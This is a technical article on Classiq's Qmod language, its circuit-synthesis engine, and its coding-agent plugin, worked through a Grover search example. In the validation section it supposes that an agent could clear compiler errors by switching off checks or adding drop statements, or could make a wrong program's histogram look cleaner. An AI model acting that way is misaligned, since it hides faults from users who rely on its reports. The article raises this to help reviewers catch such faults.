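The comparison has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. All four algorithms are simple and the test cases were small, with Grover's search running on three qubits. The Qmod and quAPL programs came from libraries by the languages' developers, while the researchers wrote the other four sets themselves, at what they call an intermediate level. Classiq's engineers probably write tidier Qmod than a newcomer would. The researchers also didn't measure how efficient the programs were, so a nine-line program could produce a larger circuit than a 44-line one.

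Qmod should help most with arithmetic, but none of the four algorithms needs much of it. A program like the knapsack example would have tested Classiq's claims better.

### Qrisp and Q#

Qrisp, which began at the German research organization Fraunhofer, is probably the closest alternative to Qmod. Like Qmod, it lets programmers write arithmetic directly on quantum numbers. In early 2025, Vax and colleagues named two main advantages of Qmod. Qrisp programmers had to declare the size and precision of each number themselves, and no other language they knew of had built-in support for arithmetic in phases and amplitudes. They also acknowledged that Qrisp had the advantage of supporting modular arithmetic with any modulus. Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers depends on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock.

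The gap between Qrisp and Qmod seems to have narrowed as both languages have changed. Do, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Quantum Programming Languages* that Qrisp programmers still choose the width of an ordinary quantum number. But Qrisp now calculates the size of a modular number from the value at which it wraps. Qmod gained library functions for modular addition and multiplication in September 2025, and for modular squaring and inversion that December. Its built-in remainder operator still works only with powers of two, according to Classiq's *Expressions*, so modular arithmetic remains more natural to write in Qrisp. Of Qmod's two special encodings, only phase still accepts a formula directly.

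Q#, Microsoft's language, offers ready-made operations for basic arithmetic that can manage their own spare qubits. Vax and colleagues say that programmers still have to combine these operations and clean up between them. That appears to remain true in 2026, since Do and colleagues list neither quantum integers nor automatic uncomputation among Q#'s features. Unlike Qrisp, Q# checks the types in quantum code before running it.

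Do and colleagues wrote the same five programs in ten languages. Shor's algorithm took 50 lines in Qrisp and 173 in Q#, mainly because of Qrisp's modular numbers. But a simulation of a simple magnetic material took 61 lines in Qrisp and 24 in Q#. As with Qmod and Grover's search, the length of a program depends heavily on whether the language has the right tool for the task.

They left Qmod out because it isn't open source, but Corrales-Garro and colleagues gave open-source availability as one reason for choosing their six languages, including Qmod. Classiq publishes a large collection of Qmod examples, which may explain the confusion, but outsiders can't inspect or modify the whole system as they can with Qrisp or Q#. *NxM-Version Programming for Quantum Software* (2026) names Classiq as an example of commercial platforms that often rely on proprietary components or tie users to one vendor.

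Classiq has made it easier to use finished programs outside its own software. *M2QCode* stated in 2025 that the company supported no quantum programming language besides Qiskit. In February 2026, Classiq added translation to Nvidia's CUDA-Q, and in July it added a function that exports circuits to Q#, Cirq and other formats. The exported file contains the gates the compiler chose, but not the original Qmod. A customer could run it without Classiq, but changing the knapsack's weight limit from 12 to 13 would require editing the Qmod model and compiling it again with Classiq's software.

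## How a Qmod model becomes an optimized circuit

Classiq calls compiling a Qmod model "synthesis". A programmer can start it with the Python function `synthesize`, which takes a model and optional settings and returns a circuit, according to Classiq's *Synthesis*. The synthesis engine uses no language model and is older than the agent. In 2024, a programmer could already use the options in Classiq's *Quantum Program Constraints* to ask for a circuit with at most 20 qubits, 100 layers and 10 controlled-NOTs. The agent calls this engine when it needs a circuit.

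Goldfriend, Reichental and colleagues (2024) describe the method in detail in *Design and synthesis of scalable quantum programs*. All of them, including Minerbi, worked at Classiq, though they declared no competing interests.

The approach comes from electronic design automation, the software that engineers use to design computer chips. An engineer describes what a chip should do, and the software turns that description into increasingly detailed ones until it reaches the physical layout. Some of this doesn't carry over to quantum computers. A wire on a chip can send the same signal to several places, but quantum states can't be copied. Chip designers can also simulate one part of a design separately, which may not work for a quantum program because that part may be entangled with the rest.

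### Limits and objectives

Users can set a maximum width and choose one quantity to minimize, such as depth, width or the number of controlled-NOTs (also called CX gates). In March 2026, Classiq removed the option to set limits on depth and gate count. Someone using IBM's Nighthawk r2 can ask for the shallowest circuit that fits on 120 qubits, but can't make the engine reject circuits deeper than 500 layers, so they have to compile the program and check its depth.

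By default, the engine doesn't minimize anything. In the 2024 version it still reused qubits where it could, because Goldfriend and colleagues wanted even the default circuits to look sensible to an expert.

Users can also choose how hard the engine searches, on a scale from 0 to 3, and set a time limit, which is five minutes by default. At the lower levels, the engine may fail to meet the user's constraints. The higher levels may take longer and give better circuits, but "neither is guaranteed", according to Classiq's *Synthesis Preferences*.

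### How the engine searches

One model can compile to many circuits, sometimes infinitely many, according to Classiq's *Optimize*. The engine starts with a graph of the program's functions and their dependencies. For each function, it has a list of possible implementations and the resources they need. In an example from Goldfriend and colleagues, a function takes 1,500 layers and 800 CX gates with no auxiliary qubits, or 300 layers and 115 CX gates with four of them.

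Suppose a program applies this function to two separate sets of data. With eight auxiliary qubits, both calls can run at once and finish in 300 layers. With four, the second call has to wait until the first has reset them, so the program takes 600 layers. With none, both calls run at once in the slower version, which takes 1,500 layers and 1,600 CX gates instead of 230. In a larger program, many functions need the same auxiliary qubits, so the best implementation of one function depends on how the others use them.

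The engine treats this as a constraint satisfaction problem, meaning a search for choices that meet all the stated limits. It chooses which function to place next, how many auxiliary qubits to give it, what depth and gate count to allow, and which earlier qubits to reuse. If a choice leaves no way to meet the limits, the engine goes back and tries another.

Trying every combination would take too long, so the engine rules many out in advance. Goldfriend and colleagues give the example of two quantities that can each be 1,500, 2,000 or 3,000 and must add up to at most 3,500. If these are the gate counts of two functions, neither can be 3,000, because the other needs at least 1,500. Once the engine chooses 2,000 for one, the other has to be 1,500. The engine also avoids comparing equivalent orderings. If a program starts with ten Hadamard gates on separate qubits, they can be applied in more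 than 3.6 million orders, all with the same effect.

Similar reasoning narrows the options for reusing qubits. Suppose three auxiliary qubits become free after layers 150, 440 and 800, and the next function needs two. Any pair that includes the last qubit is unavailable until after layer 800. The engine therefore skips the pair from layers 150 and 800 and considers the pair from layers 440 and 800, which leaves the earliest qubit free for something else.

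To minimize depth, the engine first finds any circuit that meets the limits. If that circuit's depth is 500, the engine then requires a depth below 500 and keeps searching. It repeats this until it finds nothing better, a method called branch and bound. Quick guesses, such as using the shallowest version of every function without reusing any qubits, can provide a good starting point. After the search, another step picks implementations that fit the chosen resources.

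Classiq redesigned the compiler in 2026. *Qmod-to-Qmod* (Vax, 2026) describes a series of passes that rewrite the program in increasingly restricted forms of Qmod until its operations are gates. Vax reports that compilation became more than ten times faster across Classiq's benchmarks, but doesn't mention the constraint search. The search is probably now one of the passes, an arrangement that Goldfriend and colleagues had already suggested. The engine still trades qubits for depth. Classiq says that since September, the engine has reset auxiliary qubits earlier when minimizing width, even if it must then recompute some values.

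### Three ways to add two numbers

Addition is a good example of this choice because researchers have studied it for decades. *Quantum adders* (2025) divides the designs into three main families.

A ripple-carry adder works like addition on paper, starting with the lowest digit and passing a carry to the next. It then has to work back down to erase the carries, so its depth is roughly twice the number of digits. *A new quantum ripple-carry addition circuit* (Cuccaro, Draper and colleagues, 2004) describes a version that needs only one auxiliary qubit, while an earlier design needed about one per digit.

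A carry-lookahead adder calculates carries in parallel. It works out whether each group of digits would produce a carry or pass one on, then combines neighbouring groups. Doubling the number of digits adds only a few layers, but the adder needs many auxiliary qubits to hold the intermediate results.

An adder in the Fourier basis has no carries. It applies a Fourier transform, which turns one number into a pattern of phases. The qubits of the other number then control rotations of these phases, and the adder reverses the transform. It needs no auxiliary qubits, but its gate count grows with the square of the number of digits, according to *Optimizing T and CNOT Gates in Quantum Ripple-Carry Adders and Comparators* (2024).

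The table compares the adders for two n-bit numbers, both in general and for n = 32. The ripple-carry figures are from Cuccaro and colleagues and describe a version that drops the final carry. The approximate carry-lookahead figures are from *The Fast for the Curious* (2025). The Fourier gate count follows from the standard construction, which uses one controlled rotation per pair of qubits in each of the two transforms and another n(n + 1)/2 between the transforms.

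| Adder | Main gates | Depth | Auxiliary qubits | Main gates, n = 32 | Total qubits, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 2n − 3 Toffolis, 5n − 7 CX | 2n + 2 | 1 | 61 Toffolis, 153 CX | 65 |
| Carry-lookahead | 7n Toffolis | 4 log₂ n Toffoli layers | 2n | 224 Toffolis | 128 |
| Fourier | (3n² − n)/2 controlled rotations | Proportional to n | 0 | 1,520 controlled rotations | 64 |

At 32 bits, the carry-lookahead adder has about 20 layers of Toffoli gates and the ripple-carry adder has 61. With 128 qubits available, the carry-lookahead adder is the best choice for minimizing depth. It doesn't fit on the 120-qubit Nighthawk, which leaves the ripple-carry and Fourier adders. If the limit is 64 qubits, only the Fourier adder fits. Of the two adders built from Toffoli gates, ripple-carry uses fewer, so it is the better choice for minimizing that count even with 200 qubits available.

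The choice between the ripple-carry and Fourier adders also depends on the machine. Cuccaro and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which would be easier to implement, because that depends on how difficult Toffoli gates are relative to controlled rotations. Error-corrected machines usually have to approximate each rotation with a series of simpler gates. *High Performance Quantum Modular Multipliers* (2018) counts n controlled rotations for the Fourier adder's addition step, excluding the transforms, if all gates are weighted equally. With error correction, the step's gate count grows as n log n, faster than the counts for the other adders it compares.

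To add a fixed number, such as the 1 in x² + 1, the Fourier adder can build the number into its rotation angles, while the ripple-carry adder of Cuccaro and colleagues needs n qubits to store it. Classiq's engine now has a ripple-carry version that needs only n − 3 auxiliary qubits to add a fixed number to an n-qubit variable. If fewer are available, the engine can use another design or fall back on the Fourier adder.

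### Classiq's experiments

Goldfriend and colleagues found a similar switch between adders when they compiled a block encoding of a matrix with about a million rows. A block encoding embeds a matrix in a larger quantum operation and is a common first step in quantum methods for solving linear equations. The researchers asked the engine to minimize CX gates, first with a limit of 45 qubits and then 90.

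With the lower limit, the engine chose Fourier adders and produced a circuit with 44 qubits and 1,480 CX gates. With the higher limit, it chose ripple-carry adders and produced one with 47 qubits and 842 CX gates. The second circuit has 43% fewer CX gates but exceeds the lower limit by two qubits.

Their other main example is a quantum walk, in which a "walker" moves around a circle according to the state of a coin qubit. Each step adds or subtracts 1 using multi-controlled X gates, which flip a qubit if several others are all 1. Minimizing width gave a circuit with 5 qubits and 274 CX gates, while minimizing CX gates gave 7 qubits and 120. (They say the circle has 32 positions, but with one of the five qubits used for the coin, there is room for only 16.)

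They then compared Classiq with Qiskit and two other quantum programming tools, TKET and PennyLane, on larger versions of both problems. They stopped increasing the problem size when compilation took about 1,000 seconds. For a quantum walk with N position qubits, Classiq's CX count grows as N² and TKET's as N³, so doubling N would roughly quadruple Classiq's count and multiply TKET's by eight. The counts for Qiskit and PennyLane grew even faster. Goldfriend and colleagues think this was probably because these tools compiled one of the controlled operations inefficiently.

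In their second comparison, they applied a cubic polynomial to block-encoded matrices of different sizes, and Classiq again produced circuits with fewer CX gates. They write that their approach can reduce resources "by orders of magnitude" compared with others.

The growth rates are good evidence that managing auxiliary qubits automatically helps, but experts might still be able to match Classiq's circuits with the other tools. All three offered more efficient multi-controlled X gates than the versions tested, but programmers had to declare the auxiliary qubits themselves, and the compilers didn't reuse them. Part of Classiq's advantage therefore came from using extra qubits that the tested versions in the other tools didn't use. Goldfriend and colleagues also chose the problems and wrote the programs for every tool, although they say experts made their best effort with each, and they published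 the code.

The other tools have also changed since 2024. Goldfriend and colleagues criticized existing tools for not separating a function from its implementation. Qiskit now has an adder component that lets users specify what to minimize and how many auxiliary qubits are available, according to IBM Quantum's *ModularAdderSynthesisDefault*. It works on one adder at a time rather than searching over the whole program, but a new comparison might still show a smaller gap.

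The independent comparison by Corrales-Garro and colleagues can't confirm or contradict Classiq's results, because it didn't cover the efficiency of the circuits.

### What "optimized" means

An optimized circuit from Classiq is the best one the engine found for a stated objective within the user's limits. A better circuit may exist, and a circuit optimized for width may have high depth.

The engine can only choose implementations that are in its library. In 2024, Classiq's library had two adders that write the sum over one of the inputs: a Fourier adder and a ripple-carry adder. A user with plenty of qubits who asked for minimum depth couldn't get a carry-lookahead adder of this kind unless someone added it to the library.

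Until November 2026, Classiq's engine used the Fourier adder to add one quantum variable to another without auxiliary qubits. It now usually uses a ripple-carry adder that Takahashi, Tani and Kunihiro published in 2010, which also needs no auxiliary qubits. Classiq says the change gives "far fewer CX gates and less depth". Before the change, an expert who knew the 2010 paper could have improved on the engine's additions by hand.

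The same month, Classiq improved the multi-controlled X gate. With 20 controls and no auxiliary qubits, the gate's CX count fell from 2,820 to 1,522 and its depth from 6,076 to 595. A program optimized for width in October could therefore have been about ten times deeper than necessary if it relied heavily on this gate.

Goldfriend and colleagues acknowledge that during its search the engine sometimes discards options that could lead to a better circuit, though they say they haven't seen this happen in practice. The engine also estimates the total gate count by adding up the counts for each function, without checking whether gates in neighbouring functions would cancel, so it could reject a combination that would have been smaller.

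Researchers can sometimes prove that a design is close to the best possible, at least for a single operation. *Ancilla-free optimal quantum adder* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents an adder for n-bit numbers that uses no auxiliary qubits. Its gate count grows in proportion to n and its depth to log n. No adder can do better on either measure, apart from constant factors, because the highest digit of the sum depends on all the lower ones. Cuccaro and colleagues had left open whether such a shallow adder could work with only a fixed number of auxiliary qubits. The proof covers only growth rates, so a simpler adder may still be better for 32-bit numbers. It also assumes that any two qubits can interact directly.

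### What "hardware-agnostic" means

Few chips connect every pair of qubits. On Nighthawk r2, only about 3% of pairs are connected. Classiq's engine nevertheless assumes full connectivity unless the user specifies a machine or supplies a list of connected pairs, according to Classiq's *Hardware-Aware Synthesis*. In Classiq's example, the machine has four types of gate and six qubits in a two-by-three grid, with 7 of the 15 possible pairs connected.

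With this information, the engine can choose implementations that need fewer SWAPs. Goldfriend and colleagues explain that an implementation of a multi-controlled X gate that uses more CX gates may be acceptable on a fully connected machine but not on a sparsely connected one, where each CX may require SWAPs. A compiler that receives a finished list of gates can't choose a different implementation of the original function.

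The rest of the translation is similar in other tools. IBM Quantum describes stages that assign the program's qubits to physical ones, insert SWAPs, replace gates with ones the machine supports, and simplify the result. If a machine has no gates for arbitrary rotations, Classiq's software approximates each rotation with a sequence of available gates. Users can ask for more accuracy, which usually makes the circuit longer.

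A Qmod model is hardware-agnostic in that the programmer can describe a calculation without choosing gates or a machine. For example, the software could compile the same knapsack model for machines from IBM or IonQ. The circuit, however, depends on assumptions about the hardware, so the software has to repeat the translation for each new machine and ideally choose the implementations again. The user also has to check that the circuit fits on the machine and that the error rates are low enough to give useful results.

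According to *Hardware-aware Compilation for Different Quantum Computing Platforms* (2026), the best solution for one platform may be inefficient or even impossible on another. Superconducting chips like IBM's have fixed connections, while computers that use neutral atoms as qubits can move the atoms together. Ripple-carry adders suit machines whose qubits are arranged in a line, because they mostly operate on neighbouring digits.

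Classiq reports a circuit's size both before and after translating it for a machine, and the figures can differ. Published depths are hard to compare even for the same program. An earlier version of Classiq's tutorial on x² + 1 gave a depth of 42 layers for the 16-qubit circuit and 47 for the 9-qubit one, while the current version gives 171 and 199. The difference could come from changes to the compiler or to how Classiq counts gates.

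Keeping the model separate from the circuit also helps when the compiler improves. Someone who wrote an addition in Qmod in 2024 can recompile it today and get the newer adder without changing the code, which gives some support to Classiq's claim that programs are "forward-compatible". They would still need to test the new circuit, since its gates, depth and errors on a real machine may all differ.

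## How the agent carries out a request, step by step

The agent's language model has to write a Qmod model before the synthesis engine can start. In an example from Classiq's plugin guide, the user asks the agent to use Grover's search to find every pair of 2-bit whole numbers, x and y, for which x + y is less than 4 and x·y leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The user also asks the agent to run the program and show which pairs have become more likely.

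### The parts of the agent

The plugin itself contains no language model. The customer's own coding agent, such as Claude Code, supplies that, edits files and runs commands. Classiq adds a folder of skills and the settings for connecting to its MCP server. Each skill covers one kind of work:

| Skill | What it covers | Relevant to the Grover request? |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Writing and debugging Qmod in Python | Yes |
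| Native Qmod | Writing and debugging Qmod in its own syntax | No |
| Synthesis | Compiling, including limits and hardware targets | Yes |
| Execution | Running circuits | Yes |
| Post-processing | Interpreting histograms and other results | Yes |
| Analyzer | Inspecting gate counts, depth and fit to hardware | No |
| Qiskit migration | Translating Qiskit code into Qmod | No |

The last column is inferred from the request, because Classiq shows the prompt, the code and the output but not the steps in between. Another skill guides the agent through setup, in which it checks the user's computer, installs Classiq's Python package and opens a browser window for the user to log in.

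The language model uses the MCP server to look things up. For example, if it needs the settings that the `synthesize` function accepts, it writes a request to search the documentation, and the coding agent passes the request to Classiq's server. The server's reply is added to the conversation, so the model can read it before writing the code. Classiq suggests using this same lookup to test the installation. The server is probably a better source for recent changes than the skills, which are files on the customer's computer that are updated by downloading the plugin again.

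The agent can also draw on Classiq's open-source library of functions, algorithms and applications. When a request calls for Grover's search, for example, the agent can use a tested function from the library instead of building the algorithm from gates. Classiq counts fourteen categories of algorithm and twelve fields of application in the library. Its specialists curate the library, and the company also accepts tutorials from outsiders.

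Customers can add a file about their project, which the coding agent reads at the start of every conversation. Classiq's template has fields for the location of Python, the usual simulator or quantum computer, and preferred limits for synthesis.

Classiq wrote in July that the language model "isn't the advantage". It argues that any tool can call a language model, so the useful part is the information Classiq gives the model. It also says language models are good at expressing what a program should do, but less suited to keeping track of qubit numbers, uncomputation and spare qubits. The plugin's design fits this view, since a customer can switch from Claude Code to Codex and keep the same skills. The design also means that the quality of the Qmod depends partly on a language model Classiq doesn't control.

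Classiq chooses the language model on its web platform but doesn't name it in its guide to the Quantum Engineering interface or on its product page. Classiq also doesn't say which model wrote the Grover example or how many attempts it took. If the plugin and the web interface gave different answers to the same request, a customer would struggle to tell whether the model was the reason.

### From the request to Qmod

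The agent's program has 23 lines, not counting blank ones. These are the main parts:

| Code | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x: QNum[VAR_SIZE]` and `y: QNum[VAR_SIZE]` | Gives each number two qubits, because `VAR_SIZE` is 2 |
| `vars.x + vars.y < 4` | States the first condition |
| `(vars.x * vars.y) % 4 == 2` | States the second condition, with `%` for the remainder |
| `hadamard_transform(vars)` | Puts all 16 pairs into an equal superposition |
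| `phase_oracle` | Reverses the sign of the amplitude of each pair that meets both conditions |
| `grover_operator` | Combines the sign change with a step that makes the marked pairs more likely |
| `power(2, ...)` | Applies the Grover operator twice |
| `synthesize(main)` | Compiles the program |
| `sample(qprog)` | Runs the circuit and counts the results |

The function `my_predicate` contains the two conditions and flips a result qubit if both are true. The code labels the function as a permutation and its input as const, which Qmod's cleanup rules depend on. According to Classiq's *Grover*, `phase_oracle` requires this kind of predicate. `phase_oracle` can then clean up after the sign change, as `flip_phase` does.

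The request suits Qmod's remainder operator because 4 is a power of two. If the divisor had been 3, the language model would have had to write the condition another way.

The agent probably based this program on Classiq's *Grover Operator*, a page from the library that contains the same model, with the same two conditions, the same names and the same two rounds. The two versions differ only in how they compile and run the model. A screenshot in the guide to the web interface also shows a Grover program with a struct called `GroverVars`, the name used in the library, so the web agent may well have used the same example.

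Classiq intends the agent to reuse library code, which is sensible for a standard algorithm. But here the library already contains even the conditions specific to the request, so the example can't show how well the agent translates a problem that nobody has coded before. The example also fits poorly with Classiq's argument on its product page that general AI tools struggle because quantum algorithms "don't follow templates".

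The library page does show why current examples are useful. In an older version, the programmer had to pack x and y into one array, take them apart again to test the conditions, and separate them at the end. The current version uses a struct and needs none of this. A language model that had seen only the older page in its training might still write the longer code. (The older example also required x + y to be less than 9, which is always true for two numbers no larger than 3.)

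### What the compiler decides

The program specifies no gates except the Hadamards. To test the conditions, the compiler has to arrange an addition, a multiplication and two comparisons. The sum can be as large as 6, which takes three qubits, and the product can be as large as 9, which takes four. The remainder after division by 4 is the last two binary digits, so a good compiler can skip the rest of the product. The compiler then has to combine the results of the two comparisons, and do all of this, including the cleanup, in both rounds.

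A smaller example in the plugin guide shows the same division of work. The user asks for a one-qubit number in superposition, a second number equal to 2, and their sum. The language model writes `y |= 2` and `z |= x + y` without giving a size for y or z. The compiler works out that each needs two qubits and chooses the gates for the addition. In 2,048 runs, the sum was 2 in 1,049 and 3 in 999.

For the Grover request, the decisions divide as follows:

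| Decision | Who or what makes it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which algorithm to use | User, or language model if the user doesn't say | The user asked for Grover's search |
| How to represent the problem | Language model | Two 2-qubit numbers and two conditions |
| How many rounds to run | Language model | Two |
| What to optimize | User or language model, with a default | Default |
| How to build the arithmetic from gates | Compiler | Circuits for the sum, product and comparisons |
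| When to use and reset spare qubits | Compiler | Cleanup in each round |
| Where to run the circuit, and how often | User or language model, with a default | Classiq's simulator, 2,048 runs |
| What the results mean | Language model | Which pairs have become more likely |

The row on optimization matters for Classiq's claims because the agent's code gives `synthesize` no limits or objective, so the engine doesn't minimize anything. The library version minimizes width, and an earlier copy set a 15-qubit limit. The agent can pass on such settings, but in this example the user didn't ask for any and the language model didn't add them. Someone who wants a shallow circuit for a particular machine should say so in the request or the project file.

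Compiler errors can help the language model fix its code, but they can't help it choose the number of rounds, because programs with two or three rounds both compile. The compiler can also have bugs. In its June release notes, Classiq (2026) reported fixing one that could produce incorrect circuits when a repeated block changed a number that the program later used in a comparison. A Grover program has roughly this structure, though there is no sign that the bug affected this one.

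Users of the web interface can check the agent's decisions one at a time, because it starts with a plan and shows the commands it ran at each step. Classiq suggests follow-up questions such as "Why did you choose 2 Grover iterations?" The language model would write that answer too, but the user can check this one with some arithmetic.

### Why the program uses two rounds

Of the 16 possible pairs, only (1, 2) and (2, 1) meet both conditions. The pairs (2, 3) and (3, 2) have a product of 6, which also leaves a remainder of 2, but their sum is too large.

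After the Hadamards, every pair has an amplitude of 1/4. Measuring at this point would give a correct pair one time in eight, the same as guessing.

Each round has two steps. The first reverses the sign of the correct pairs' amplitudes, so two amplitudes are −1/4 and the other fourteen are still 1/4. The average of all sixteen is then 3/16. The second step, called the diffuser, reflects every amplitude about the average, so each new amplitude is twice the average minus the old one. This gives 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8 for each correct pair and 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8 for each wrong pair.

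Squaring 5/8 and doubling it for the two correct pairs gives a probability of 0.781. Repeating the two steps gives the other rows of this table:

| Rounds | Amplitude of each correct pair | Amplitude of each wrong pair | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.781 |
| 2 | 0.688 | −0.063 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 0.406 | −0.219 | 0.330 |

The third round makes the result much worse. By then the wrong pairs have negative amplitudes, so after the sign change every amplitude is negative, and so is the average. Reflecting about that average shrinks the correct pairs' amplitudes and makes the wrong pairs' amplitudes larger in magnitude.

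A formula gives the same probabilities without tracking each amplitude. All the correct pairs have the same amplitude, and so do all the wrong ones, so an arrow on a flat page can represent the whole state. The horizontal direction stands for the wrong pairs and the vertical direction for the correct ones. If the arrow has length 1, its height squared is the chance of a correct answer. At the start, the arrow is at an angle θ above the horizontal, where

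sin²θ = 2/16 = 1/8

This makes θ about 20.7 degrees. The sign change reflects the arrow in the horizontal axis, from θ to −θ. The diffuser then reflects it in its original direction. Since −θ is 2θ below that direction, the arrow ends up 2θ above it, at 3θ. Every further round also adds 2θ, or about 41.4 degrees, so after k rounds the chance of a correct answer is

sin²((2k + 1)θ)

The ideal angle is 90 degrees, where the arrow points straight up and a wrong answer is impossible. The arrow is at about 62 degrees after one round, 104 after two and 145 after three, so two rounds come closest.

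Boyer, Brassard and colleagues derived this formula in *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (1996). Their rule for choosing the number of rounds is to divide 45 degrees by θ and round down. Here the division gives 2.17, so the rule also gives two rounds.

θ depends on the number of correct answers, which someone running a search may not know. If the user had left out the condition on x + y, four of the 16 pairs would qualify and θ would be exactly 30 degrees. One round would then give a correct pair every time. A second round would take the arrow to 150 degrees, where all 16 pairs are equally likely and the chance of a correct answer is 1/4. That one extra round would make the histogram look as if the program had done nothing.

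The effect can be more extreme in large searches. Boyer and colleagues give the example of finding one correct answer among about a million possibilities, which takes 804 rounds. If there are four correct answers, the same 804 rounds find one of them less than once in a million runs, which is worse than guessing. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) explains that the state rotates twice as fast with four answers as with one. So by the time the program stops, the state has rotated past the correct answers and consists almost entirely of wrong ones.

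The ready-made `grover_search` function in Classiq's library doesn't remove this difficulty, because the user or the language model still has to supply the number of rounds. For 16 pairs, an agent could list the answers with a few lines of ordinary Python and calculate θ, but then it would no longer need the quantum search. In this example, the agent may have kept the 2 rounds from the library. That approach would fail if the agent changed the condition without updating the number.

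When the number of correct answers to a search is unknown, Boyer and colleagues start with a very small upper limit on the number of rounds, choose a number below it at random, run that many rounds and check the result. If the result is wrong, they raise the limit by a fifth and try again. When correct answers are rare, this takes on average less than four times as many rounds as it would if their number were known. An agent could write this as a loop around the quantum program.

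One round is sometimes a better choice than two. Boyer and colleagues point out that stopping early and repeating the search after a failure can take less work on average. In Classiq's example, one round succeeds 78.1% of the time, so finding a correct pair takes an average of 1.28 rounds, compared with 2.12 when each attempt uses two rounds. On a noisy machine, an expert might well prefer one round because the circuit is about half as deep and the two correct pairs would still stand out in the histogram. The user would have to ask for one round or rely on the language model to choose it.

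### Reading the results

The plugin guide gives frequencies of 0.481 for (1, 2) and 0.463 for (2, 1). Together they make 0.944, against 0.945 from the formula.

The close agreement is expected. The code calls `sample` without naming a machine, and according to Classiq's *Execution*, the program then runs on the company's simulator. An ideal simulator adds no errors, so any difference from the formula should come from chance, as with the Bell state. Classiq's *Execution Tutorial* lists a default of 2,048 runs, and about 1,936 of them should give a correct pair. The actual count typically differs from that by about 10.

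Classiq prints the full counts on the library page: 985 for (1, 2) and 949 for (2, 1), or 1,934 in total. These counts, and the one for (2, 2), round to the frequencies in the plugin guide, which lists no other pairs. Two independent sets of results would be unlikely to match this closely, so the guide probably shows the library's results, or results generated with the same random seed. In an earlier copy of the library page, the counts were 989 and 956. In the oldest version, which also had two correct pairs out of 16, the correct pairs came up in 953 of 1,000 runs. All three results are close to the formula's 94.5%.

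The 0.006 for (2, 2) has no special meaning. It represents 13 runs, where about 8 were expected for each wrong pair, and two other wrong pairs that the guide leaves out also came up 13 times.

These results are good evidence that the compiled circuit marks the right two pairs and that the compiler repeated the search correctly. They don't measure how the circuit would perform on a real chip. In the *Execution Tutorial*, Classiq simulates a three-qubit program with the noise of an IBM machine. The program has only three gates, yet 49 of the 2,048 runs, or 2.4%, gave results that would be impossible without noise. The Grover circuit does arithmetic and then undoes it in both rounds, so it needs many more gates and would probably lose more accuracy.

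The library version ends with a check that the agent's code leaves out. It uses ordinary Python to test each measured pair against the two conditions and adds a column showing whether the pair is correct. This check is easy for a search and doesn't depend on the quantum circuit. It would catch a wrong pair that the circuit had made more likely by mistake. But if the language model had misunderstood the request, the check would miss the error because it would contain the same wrong conditions.

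## What "validated" and "compilable" guarantee

Different checks catch different faults, so Classiq's description of the agent's programs as "fully validated and compilable" could mean several things. Four separate properties are involved:

| Property | Meaning | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | The compiler accepts the Qmod model and produces a circuit | Compiler |
| The circuit matches the model | The gates do what the Qmod text describes | Compiler, through the way it builds the circuit |
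| The model matches the request | The Qmod text describes the problem the user meant | User |
| The result is good enough | The answers are accurate enough to act on | User |

"Compilable" means only that the code compiles, while "validated" could refer to any of the other properties. In July, Classiq used "validated" to describe its library, writing that the agent builds on "validated, canonical components". Well-tested components are useful, but a program made from them can still be wrong if its conditions or number of rounds don't fit the request.

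### What the compiler checks

Qmod's compiler works out the sizes of numbers, adds the steps that reset local variables, and rejects code that would make the reset unreliable. If a program compiles, the user therefore has good reason to think the circuit does what the Qmod text describes. Successful compilation isn't proof, because the compiler can have bugs, like the one Classiq fixed in June.

Programmers can also switch off the permutation and const checks for a function, using settings that Classiq calls `disable_perm_check` and `disable_const_checks`.

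The `drop` statement makes the compiler stop tracking a variable and leave its qubits as they are. Classiq's *Quantum Variables* warns that these qubits "may be dirty and entangled with functional qubits". The compiler normally rejects the Bell-state function with an unreturned qubit. If the programmer drops that qubit, the compiler should accept the function, but the entanglement remains.

This matters more when an agent writes the code. An agent that gets an error about uncomputation may be able to clear it either by correcting the program or by adding one of these statements. There is no evidence that Classiq's agent adds them instead of fixing the program, but a reviewer could start by searching the code for them, since each one marks a place where the compiler relies on the author.

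### Faulty versions of the Grover program

The Grover request was for pairs of 2-bit numbers with x + y less than 4 and a product that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Classiq's program handles this correctly. The table compares it with four hypothetical faulty versions, using the formula for Grover's search and assuming an ideal simulator.

| Version | Does it compile in Qmod? | Expected counts in 2,048 runs | Chance that one run meets the full request |
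|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, two rounds | Yes | 968 for each correct pair, 8 for each other pair | 94.5% |
| Sum cut to two bits, two rounds | Not as the agent wrote it, because the compiler sizes the sum | 128 for every pair | 12.5% |
| Condition on the sum missing, two rounds | Yes | 128 for every pair | 12.5% |
| Condition on the sum missing, one round | Yes | 512 for each of four pairs, 0 for the rest | 50% |
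| Both conditions, three rounds | Yes | 338 for each correct pair, 98 for each other pair | 33.0% |

With only two bits for the sum, 2 + 3 would wrap around to 1. Every two-bit number is less than 4, so the condition would exclude nothing, and (2, 3) and (3, 2) would qualify alongside the two correct pairs. With four answers, the second round would be one too many and would leave every pair with a probability of 1/16.

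Someone building the adder from gates could easily make this mistake. Qmod's type inference prevents it here by giving the sum three bits. It would not prevent the mistake if the agent first stored the sum in an existing two-qubit variable, as in the 1.4·x example.

Leaving out the condition on the sum has the same effect on the results, but type inference can't help. The compiler receives only the Qmod text, which is still a valid program without the condition, but for a different problem.

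An agent could make the mistake harder to see by improving the search without rereading the request. A flat histogram looks suspicious, and an agent that noticed it might work out that four pairs qualify and reduce the number of rounds to one. The histogram would then show only four equal bars and look cleaner than the correct program's, but half the runs would give a pair whose sum is 5.

With three rounds, the program describes the right problem but searches badly. Over 2,048 runs, each correct pair still comes up more than three times as often as any incorrect one, so a user who reads the whole histogram would find the answers. But a program that acts on a single measurement would usually fail. On a real chip, noise would reduce the gap in frequency between correct and incorrect pairs.

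For a problem this small, the user can find every fault in the table by listing all 16 pairs and testing them against the original wording. For a search too large to list, the user can still check any answer the program returns, but can't easily tell whether it has missed others.

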